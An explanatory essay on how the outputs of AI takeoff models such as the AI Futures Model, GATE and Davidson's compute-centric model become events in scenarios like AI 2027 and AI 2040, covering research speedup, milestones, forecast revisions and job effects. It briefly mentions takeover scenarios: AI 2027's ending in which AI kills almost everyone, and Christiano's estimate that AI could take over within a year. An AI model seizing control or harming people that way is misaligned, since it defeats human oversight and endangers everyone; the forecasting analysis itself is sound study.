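# Turning the Outputs of AI Takeoff Models into Events in Stories

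## From a model's output to an event in a story

A takeoff model quantitatively describes how fast AI capabilities, and sometimes the economy, advance once AI helps to improve AI. Its output is a set of curves showing, for example, how much computing power there is or how many tasks are automated by a given date. Scenario writers turn these curves into stories in which companies release products, governments react and people lose their jobs. This translation helps readers picture the numbers, but it also adds much content that didn't come from any model.

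*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read story of this kind, puts the research speedup at 1.5 for early 2026. This means that AI software progress runs 1.5 times faster with AI help than it would with humans alone, so a lab does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The scene for the same months, "Coding Automation", shows a fictional company, OpenBrain, using its model Agent-1 in-house to speed up its research. Rivals catch up with OpenBrain's previous model, one of them with a model that anyone may download, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1 to the public. Agent-1 resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. OpenBrain's executives start to worry about China stealing it.

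The 1.5 determines only one sentence of this, the one in which OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. It does not determine whether the company releases the model, how far behind its rivals are, or whether its leaders are thinking about spies. It also does not give the overall pace of AI progress. AI 2027 attributes only about half of that progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a 50% gain in algorithmic progress speeds up overall progress by roughly 25%.

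### The models and the stories

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also known as the Full Takeoff Model, starts from the computing power needed to train something like a human brain. It then calculates how much more computing power is needed for AI to go from automating 20% of the tasks in AI research and development to automating all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that newer data move that date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

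Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the chain to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase goes back into AI. Users set the parameters and get curves for output, consumption, investment and automation.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, is narrower. It mainly projects how AI's ability to automate and speed up AI software research will change over time. The milestones along the way range from the automated coder (AI so useful that a leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) to superintelligence.

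*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, runs from mid-2025 through the automation of AI research in 2027 and then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down. Its website shows statistics beside the text that change as the reader scrolls. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, called this a "sliding dashboard" when he announced *AI 2027*.

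*AI 2040* followed in July 2026, first reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence for ten years, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

### Four variables

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A lab that keeps the same chips but finds a training method that needs a tenth of the calculation has ten times the effective compute. This definition is less solid than it looks, because the two methods have to be compared at equal capability, which requires a way to measure capability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project concedes this and adds that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

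The fraction of tasks automated is the share of work that AI can do or does, usually weighted by the work's economic value at a base date. If AI can do the tasks behind 20 of every 100 dollars of wages in the base year, the fraction is 20%. Models differ in which tasks they include. Davidson's 2023 model covers tasks in AI research and development, including hardware, while GATE covers labour tasks across the economy and the AI Futures Model covers coding tasks inside an AI company. "Half of tasks automated" may therefore mean upheaval across the economy or only for the programmers at one company, and a writer who uses the phrase without checking which tasks it covers can badly misjudge the scale of the event.

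The 1.5 above is an example of a research speedup. Research speedup is easy to confuse with coding uplift, which is how much more productive programmers are when they use AI. Anthropic, a leading AI company, surveyed its technical staff and got a median coding uplift of 2. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) takes this to imply a research speedup well below 2, because researchers who code twice as fast still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

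Economists track growth in gross world product (GWP), the total value of the world's output in a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year. At that rate, world output doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

A single model may not include all four. The AI Futures Model, for example, leaves out the automation of the wider economy, so a writer who works from it alone has no curve on which to base a recession or a wave of layoffs.

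### Three steps

The writer starts by reading a value at the date of the scene, which means choosing one curve from the many the model produces. When the AI Futures Project released its model, Eli Lifland, a forecaster there and a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a median date of mid-2032 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Those dates included Lifland's own adjustments to the model, which gave late 2030 when run on Lifland's parameters. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of data.

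One parameter can matter even more than that. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, bases one of its forecasting methods on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. The original AI Futures Model relied on the same measure. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the setting for whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A novel in which it arrives in 2028 could be entirely different from one in which it arrives in 2049.

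A story can also be faithful to a model without using its median date. *AI 2027* places its superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in March 2027. The model of the time, on Lifland's settings, gave a median of December 2028, but all the forecasters involved placed 2027 among the most likely years. These are consistent because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks well before its median. Using the early date is a choice about how to read the model, and writers ought to state that choice.

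The writer then needs a rule that ties the value to a milestone or to an indicator that people in the story could notice. For example, the AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The group estimated in August 2026 that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Under this rule, a writer who moves one year along the curve can have the company report ten times the revenue. But the group expects revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year, so the same point on the curve could also support a report of five to seven times the revenue.

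The rules that connect a model's output to events involving jobs are even looser. Users of *GATE* choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do or leave the labour force for good. The fraction of tasks automated can be the same in both. Participants at Threshold 2030, a meeting on AI's economic effects, built longer chains. The *Conference Report* describes models that connect observables, such as the median length of a clinical trial in 2030, to productivity across the economy through variables such as the regulation of AI drug-testing. Each added link makes the scene easier to check but also adds an assumption that could be wrong.

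The writer still has to decide who acts, what they release, and who objects. In AI 2027, for example, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington in late 2026, which can't be read off a curve for compute or research speed. The writer also decides what to leave out. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months, but left out the smaller releases for brevity.

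A story that fills each month with whatever is most likely will have too few startling events, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. If some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of every month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred by being too uneventful.

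### Read off, derived, invented

Events in these stories fall into three classes, according to what fixes their content.

An event is read off the model when it restates one of the model's outputs in words. For example, "OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster" only restates a research speedup of 1.5. The term describes an event's content, not whether the model or the story came first. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors used the compute forecasts in the story early on, while the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained their reasoning afterwards.

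An event is derived from a model's output when a stated rule leads from the output to the event. In March 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, and the scenario shows the calculation. OpenBrain devotes 6% of its compute to running Agent-3, which needs about as much computation to run as a model with ten trillion parameters would today. That allows roughly 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed. A reader who doubts the 6% can change it and recalculate the number of copies. *AI 2040* also has figures of this sort, such as the 98.5% of existing AI chips that the two governments track down in its arms-control deal. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a supplement explains the method behind that estimate.

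Everything else is invented, meaning that neither the model's output nor a stated rule supplies it. For example, the American defence department hires OpenBrain through a particular type of contract. The authors say in a note that they have no confidence that this is the most likely arrangement, and that they chose it "for the sake of concreteness". Invented details can still be well informed. The authors thought hard about what goals an advanced AI would have, and Lifland recalls giving the version in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Other inventions are stylistic, and the AI Futures Project credits Scott Alexander, who rewrote the draft, with "the fun parts of the text".

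Showing the arithmetic behind an event does not mean the event was derived from a model. "AI 2027" has OpenBrain pay human workers $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks, based on 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. The multiplication is right, but no model yields the figure of 20,000 workers, so the total is invented.

Many sentences combine a figure from a model with an event the writers chose. AI 2027 says that if China steals Agent-1, it could speed up its research by nearly 50%. The size of the gain comes from the speedup of 1.5. The writers decided that Chinese intelligence would attempt a theft and, a year later, succeed in stealing the next model.

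### Drift and forecast error

Drift is a conflict between an event in the story and the number it is based on. A reader can find it with simple arithmetic as soon as the story is published. Forecast error is a difference between the story and what later happens, so it takes time to show.

*AI 2027* has a small, clear case of drift. OpenBrain's new datacenters will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP (floating point operations, the individual calculations of a training run), "a thousand times more than GPT-4". But a few lines earlier, GPT-4's figure is given as 2×10^25, which makes the ratio 500. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 may be another case. A note estimates about eight copies per working superhuman coder, which makes 25,000 coders, while the main text describes a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders. The two figures agree only if each AI coder is worth two of the best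 humans, an assumption the note doesn't include. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This presumably means 200-fold growth, since the same footnote has the average person's real wealth rising about 200 times. Growth of that size would be about 70% a year, more than twice Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

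The story predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project found that the best actual score was 74.5%. This was a plain forecast error, and nothing in the story contradicted the 85% figure.

The two faults can occur separately, and a story that conflicts with its own numbers may still come true. If a company trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the forecast will have been right, but "a thousand times" will still be wrong. For a starker, invented example, suppose a story sets the research speedup at 1.1 and in the same month has the leading lab dismiss all its programmers because AI now does their work. *AI 2027* estimates that AI that good at coding would speed up algorithmic progress about fourfold, so the scene contradicts the story's number. If a lab then did exactly this in that month, the writer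 would deserve credit for predicting it, but the event would not count in the model's favor.

Drift also makes forecasts harder to score reliably. *AI 2027*'s published graph of AI's coding time horizon did not match its model because of an error. When the team later checked the forecast against METR's measurements, they found that actual progress was 0.66 times the pace of the graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. The forecast was therefore about 50% too fast if scored by the graph, or almost exactly on time if scored by the model's trajectory.

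A story's events can be accurate even when the numbers behind them are wrong, and accurate numbers don't guarantee accurate events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", to be "very on-point". It had meanwhile lowered its estimates of the real research speedup, and counted the speedup as behind the story's schedule. The chapter's events evidently did not require the story's speedup of 1.5, so their accuracy is weak evidence for that figure. In the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", the figures held up fairly well. The story has China's best company about six months behind the American leader, and the measured gap was about seven months. But the chapter's main event, the Chinese leadership merging the country's AI projects into one national effort, had not happened.

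## What compute and research speed determine about events in AI labs

The AI Futures Model covers one company, the leading AI developer, and has 33 parameters. Data support some of them, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest "intuitive guesses", which users can replace with their own. The model gives a writer a fairly detailed account of how fast research goes inside the company, but almost nothing about what the company does with the results.

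### From chips to research speed

The model's inputs are yearly forecasts of the company's computing power and number of human researchers. If a chip factory burns down in the story, or investors lose confidence, the curves stay the same until the writer lowers these inputs by hand.

The model calculates effective compute, which stands for capability, from the company's computing power and the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger fraction of the coding tasks. This fraction follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, because the modellers expect AI to do all of the coding eventually. If the curve levelled off at 100%, it would approach that level without ever reaching it.

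Even when AI automates most coding tasks, the remaining ones limit how much faster the work gets done. If AI instantly does half of the programmers' work, they finish in half the time. If it does 90%, they finish in a tenth of the time. Going from 50% to 90% therefore makes them five times as fast, while going from nothing to 50% only doubles their speed. The limit is slightly weaker in the AI Futures Model, where extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others.

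Programmers who work faster can set up experiments sooner, but the experiments still need chips to run on. The model therefore calculates the number of experiments the company can run from both coding labour and computing power. It multiplies this number by research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI's taste also improves with effective compute. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly and then quickly.

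The product of experiments and taste is research effort, and it improves the software according to a standard equation from growth economics:

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again. The research speedup comes from comparing this progress with what humans would achieve alone.

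The effect of extra research effort depends on β. Suppose AI permanently doubles that effort. If β were zero, software would improve twice as fast forever. If β is 0.5, software improves twice as fast at first, but the pace then falls back towards what it would have been without AI. Software ends up four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* left out this slowdown. The AI Futures Project says it hadn't noticed the assumption, and has since fixed it.

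Once AI does all the research, the pace depends largely on whether its research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the newer model's median case with Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In the older model, behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 30 months in the first case and 11 in the second. Growth in computing power, which the older model left out, would shorten the 30 months somewhat. But a story paced for one case would still look badly wrong in the other, and both are possible in the newer model, where doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

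### Milestones that rest on hypothetical choices

The AI Futures Project defines five milestones in AI development. The last two concern abilities outside AI research, and the model calculates them very roughly.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test used in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | AI that can do all of a leading lab's coding | In a present-day lab, using 5% of the lab's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
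| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that can do all AI research and development | It passes the AC test and, using 1% of the lab's computing power, matches the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the lab's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI that exceeds the lab's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | It has the same computing budget as the SAR, with the gaps measured in standard deviations |
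| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs at that level of quality |

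*AI 2027* used a stricter coding milestone, the superhuman coder. To qualify, an AI had to match what a lab could do with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its current best but 30 times faster.

All of these tests are hypothetical, and the one for the automated coder is especially easy to misread. Real companies can keep both their software engineers and AI. Suppose a lab's programmers produce 100 units of software without AI, AI produces 101 without programmers, and together they produce 150. The AI meets the test for an automated coder, but the lab would lose about a third of its output if it dismissed the programmers. Whether it dismisses anyone depends on what the programmers cost, what they add and what else they could do. The model covers none of these factors, so a writer who includes a mass layoff on the day the automated coder arrives is inventing it.

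In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines in 2020, defines AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary. She also describes a much weaker milestone, "adequacy", which is reached when AI can make any progress at all without humans. At that point, a newspaper in a story could truthfully report that AI does AI research by itself, even though firing the researchers would still be a catastrophe for the company. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A writer who takes a date from one forecaster and a definition from another can therefore misdate an event by years.

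The later milestones are even harder to turn into scenes. If a lab's best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above its median, a superintelligent AI researcher is 7.5 above. On a normal curve, about one person in 30 trillion would be that capable, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines researchers drawn from parallel Earths. A writer has no human example to work from and has to invent what the AI does in the scene.

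TED-AI has the opposite problem, because it sounds easier to picture than it is. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it in passing as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but the model only requires an AI that can do any 10% of American remote jobs using half of the country's AI computing power. An AI that only just passed this test could do perhaps 20% of those jobs if it used every AI chip in the country. A story could therefore reach TED-AI while most office workers are still working.

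### How much a speedup shortens the calendar

If effective compute grows tenfold a year and better algorithms supply half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, then algorithms and computing power each contribute a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly 10. The even split is only an illustration. In most of the AI Futures Model's simulations, software supplies more than half of the progress towards human-level AI.

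A research speedup acts only on the algorithmic half of progress, so the overall pace is 0.5 plus half the speedup. A speedup of 1.5 gives a pace of 1.25, which shortens a tenfold step from 12 months to 9.6. A lab that would have reached the next step in January reaches it in the middle of the previous October.

| Research speedup | Overall pace | Time for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 1 | 12 months |
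| 1.5 | 1.25 | 9.6 months |
| 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 25 | 13 | 4 weeks |
| 250 | 125.5 | 3 days |

A writer who divides a 12-month step by the speedup gets 8 months for a speedup of 1.5 and 2.4 months for a speedup of 5. Both are too short, because the speedup applies only to the share of growth that comes from algorithms. With a speedup of 5, the step takes 3.2 months if algorithms supply 70% of the growth and 5.5 months if they supply 30%.

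The bottom row of the table is not a believable event, because a lab that discovers a better training method has to train a model with it before capabilities improve, and large training runs take much longer than three days. The AI Futures Model did not include this training time until its developers added it in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The table also doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find, so it works best for the first step after a speedup begins. Over several steps, the speedup has to keep rising to maintain the same pace.

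### Why one parameter can move a date by two decades

To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that takes. The original version extended the trend in METR's time horizon, and its users guessed which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

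In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa objects to this use of METR's own measurements. He argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether successive doublings get easier. Changing this factor can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A small change in how quickly successive doublings speed up or slow down can move the arrival of an automated coder by years. Suppose AI can do coding tasks that take a person four hours, and an automated coder must be able to do tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. The length of tasks AI can do must then double about nine times. If each doubling takes six months, the nine take four and a half years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before,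 they take about three years, and if each takes 10% more, almost seven. The gap between the last two cases is nearly four years, and it would be wider if more doublings were needed.

The AI Futures Project argues for the faster trend. If AI will one day beat humans at coding tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never does. Kokotajlo finds this persuasive but also tried the steady trend. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, it delayed the automated coder by five years to 2034, or only to 2030 with the faster doublings of recent years. The five-year delay is much smaller than Kwa's swing, but it is enough to put a scene under a different president.

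Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and leaves out the time horizon. Its main equation is:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S and β are as before, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. When AI can do half of the tasks, all the humans move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power help. In Kwa's ranges, α is between 0.1 and 0.35.

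If α is as low as 0.2 and the number of people and chips stays the same, automating half of all research tasks raises research output by only 15%, and automating 99% of them multiplies it by about 2.5. So a lab where AI does 99% of the research may not be in the middle of an explosion, though a writer may well assume it is. In this model, most of the lab's extra output could come from having more chips.

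Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, though his note gives both the middle and the end of the year. The model never reaches an automated coder, because the fraction of tasks automated approaches 100% but never gets there. Kwa chose this and other assumptions to be conservative, and still found that research output would grow between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work and calls the parameter values educated guesses. The agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a simplified version of the other.

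Writers can rely more on the order of events than on their dates. In the AI Futures Model, automated coding comes before superhuman research by definition, since a superhuman AI researcher must also pass the test for an automated coder. A date such as March 2027 can change when the model is revised. With median settings, the time-horizon model published with *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from early automation, and about a year each to slower growth in chips and staff, to counting the chips that experiments need, and to new parameter estimates. Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling rather than new observations of the world.

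### Three ways to anchor the automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described the reliance on time horizon as a huge weakness, for much the same reasons Kwa had given. It added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, one using coding uplift and the other using revenue.

The project's preferred measure is coding uplift, which is how many times more productive programmers are with AI than without it. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one, and the simplest version assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that uplift was 2, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder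 arrives in May 2028.

This gives a writer a timetable. Programmers become three times as productive in January 2027, five times in June and nine times in November. By November, a character can notice that a job which used to take nine weeks takes one. But the timetable depends heavily on its starting point, which is hard to measure. If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If the uplift was 4, the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the calculation gives September 2027.

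A writer who uses time horizon as the anchor can describe a task an AI can do, such as a coding project that would take a skilled person a month. This makes a good scene because readers can compare the task with their own work. They learn less about whether the company still needs programmers, because nobody knows how long a horizon is enough to replace them. Kokotajlo also worried that METR might give up on measuring horizons by 2027, since longer tasks cost more and more to build and to test on people. Characters in a story set after that may have no official figure.

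Revenue suits scenes about investors and the press. The project extends its rule linking capabilities to revenue, then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an automated coder. But revenue depends on much besides capability, including profit margins, how many chips the company uses to serve customers, and what it chooses to sell. If a lab in the story keeps its best model secret, its revenue could stay flat while its capabilities rise quickly, and a writer who inferred its capabilities from its revenue would badly underestimate them.

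All three anchors gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same person chose all the estimates, and the project admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. The three forecasters also disagreed. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

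### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, those dates were outdated. The forecasters who wrote the November update now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. That milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, which Lifland had expected in mid-2032 less than a year before. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

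The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. With the even split used above, it would take a research speedup of 2.4 to produce that overall speedup. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that fast by November 2026.

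The team then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

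The earliest date deserves the least trust because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the team hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. When the team also required the simulations to match an estimate of the pace in May 2026, the date moved later. The team also used the simulations to judge which settings were plausible for the research-taste method, so that method isn't an independent check on them. None of the other three methods accounts for AI speeding up research further, which would make their dates earlier.

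Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but not the conclusion. The first objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while TED-AI has to match experts in every field. People who expect a long wait often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research, which could take years to collect, and METR's report has no bearing on that. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from extra chips for experiments. The first objection seems right. It doesn't weaken the forecast for AI research, but it makes the 35–65% for TED-AI look much less secure, and scenes outside the lab depend mainly on TED-AI.

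Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

*AI 2040* shows how quickly a story with specific dates can fall behind its authors' forecasts. It came out four months before the November update, and its American and Chinese governments sign a treaty in 2029. The AI Futures Project says it needed a concrete timeline to write a concrete scenario. By November, its forecasts implied that AI would probably be doing all AI research by itself before the treaty was signed. A revised version would need either an earlier treaty or a very different negotiation.

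### What the company does with it

A writer who knew the exact date of every milestone would still have to decide most of what happens at the company. The milestones describe what an AI could do in the lab, and the company might release that AI the same week, a year later or never. In August the AI Futures Project began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside the leading company and how much the publicly available models would speed it up. The gap between the two depends partly on what the company decides to release.

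The curves also don't determine what the product is or how much it costs. An automated coder could reach customers as a programming tool, as a service that delivers finished software, or only indirectly, through better versions of the company's other products. A revenue forecast of $100 billion fits a story about a household product with 100 million customers who each pay $1,000 a year, but it also fits a story about corporate contracts with 100,000 companies that each pay $1 million a year.

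The model leaves out rivals because it follows only the leading company. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, a year or two late, but didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain. A smaller lead would change much of the plot even if the model's curve stayed the same. A company two years ahead can keep its best model secret, while one two months ahead may have to release it to keep its customers and investors.

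Since August 2026, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The project had been unclear about this before, and some of its forecasters had been working on different assumptions. If a story has Congress limit training runs, the curve applies only up to that point. After that, the writer has to lower the model's computing power to match the new law or give up the curve's dates.

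## What task automation and growth determine about jobs and the economy

A writer who wants a story to include a boom, a wave of layoffs or a fight over benefits needs an economic model as well as the AI Futures Model. Economic models calculate growth, wages and sometimes unemployment from the fraction of tasks automated. That fraction means different things in different models, and a writer who chooses one meaning still has to decide who loses a job.

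### What counts as automated

Tom Davidson's 2023 model applied the idea to the whole economy as well as to AI research. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarised its forecast at the time as about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. "Can do" means only that such AI exists, and employers may not have bought it yet.

GATE also measures automation by what AI can do. In a note to *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain that the model reaches full automation when AI can do any labour task, though AI may not be doing them all by then. The tasks come from a fixed list covering the world's labour. GATE doesn't account for manual tasks being harder to automate than cognitive ones, or for new tasks appearing over time.

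*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, covers the United States up to 2030. It calculates the share of work that AI performs by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks. It weights each task by its share of total pay in 2024. If AI can review contracts but lawyers use it for only six contracts in ten, the second share is 60%.

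In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks at the start of 2030 and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so it does 30% of all work. In the model, AI does only cognitive work, defined as management, professional, sales and office jobs. These jobs employ 62% of American workers, so 30% of all work is 48% of cognitive work. AI does nine tenths of its work alone and the rest alongside a person, so it does 27% of all work alone. A newspaper in a story set that month could truthfully print 50%, 48%, 30% or 27%, depending on which share it was reporting.

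A model also needs to specify how easily one task can substitute for another. In a hospital, for example, even unlimited free diagnoses wouldn't make up for a shortage of nurses. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one, each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Below one, a task's share shrinks as it becomes cheaper, and a larger share goes to the tasks that are still scarce. All three models use an elasticity below one.

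| Model | Work counted | What the fraction measures | Elasticity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | All human jobs, weighted by economic value | What AI can do | Below 1 |
| GATE | The world's labour tasks, from a fixed list | What AI can do | About 0.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues | US labour tasks, weighted by share of pay in 2024 | What AI does, with its reach as a separate number | 0.5 |

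### One firm, three stories

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and AI takes over a fifth of all its tasks, measured by the hours they take, at almost no cost. If the firm keeps its output the same, it needs 80 people. If it produces 25% more, it needs all 100, because 80 times 1.25 is 100. If the automated fifth is all the work of the 20 people who answer customers' calls, those 20 jobs disappear in either case. With output up 25%, the firm would hire 20 people in its other departments, so its headcount would stay at 100 even though 20 people lost their jobs.

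"A fifth of tasks automated" is accurate in all three stories. To choose between them, the writer has to know how much more customers buy when the price falls. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on all its savings, its price falls by 20%. If customers keep spending the same amount, they buy 25% more and the firm still needs all its workers. If demand responds half as strongly (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises by about 12% and the firm needs 89 of every 100 workers. A firm that wins customers from its rivals might even hire, but the rivals would then lay people off.

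Whether a firm has to lay people off also depends on how fast it must shrink. In Korinek and colleagues' model, cognitive workers normally quit at a rate of 0.63% a month. A firm that stopped replacing them would go from 100 employees to 80 in about three years without dismissing anyone. If it had to get there in six months, about four people would leave and it would have to dismiss the other 16. So a layoff scene needs a date by which the firm must have shrunk, which can't be read from the fraction of tasks automated.

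### The extreme scenario, link by link

The extreme scenario assumes that the share of all work performed by AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The 2026 figure assumes that AI affects 14% of tasks, an estimate based on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and that people use AI about 10% of the times they do those tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values and give no probability for any of their scenarios. The middle scenario, with 5.4% growth, is close to what the median answers in their survey of American adults imply.

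AI also makes each task it performs much cheaper. In the extreme scenario productivity on those tasks rises 2.2-fold, or 0.8 in natural logarithms. A rough formula gives the effect on the productivity of the whole economy:

gain = labour's share of income × share of work AI performs × log gain per task

This is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 14%. The exact solution is 13.4%. The rest of the growth comes mainly from investment. AI raises the return on capital, so investors supply more capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI, and GDP is 32% larger.

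Growth reaches 15% only in the final year. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so a chapter set in early 2027 could follow the extreme scenario and still describe an economy that feels ordinary.

The 15% also depends on how fast AI spreads, which is easy to overlook when a model's results list a growth rate next to a share of tasks. If AI took 14 years to reach the same 30% of work, a 32% gain in GDP would add about two percentage points a year to growth instead of about eight. If AI then spread no further, growth would fall back towards the usual 2%, even with AI still doing 30% of the work.

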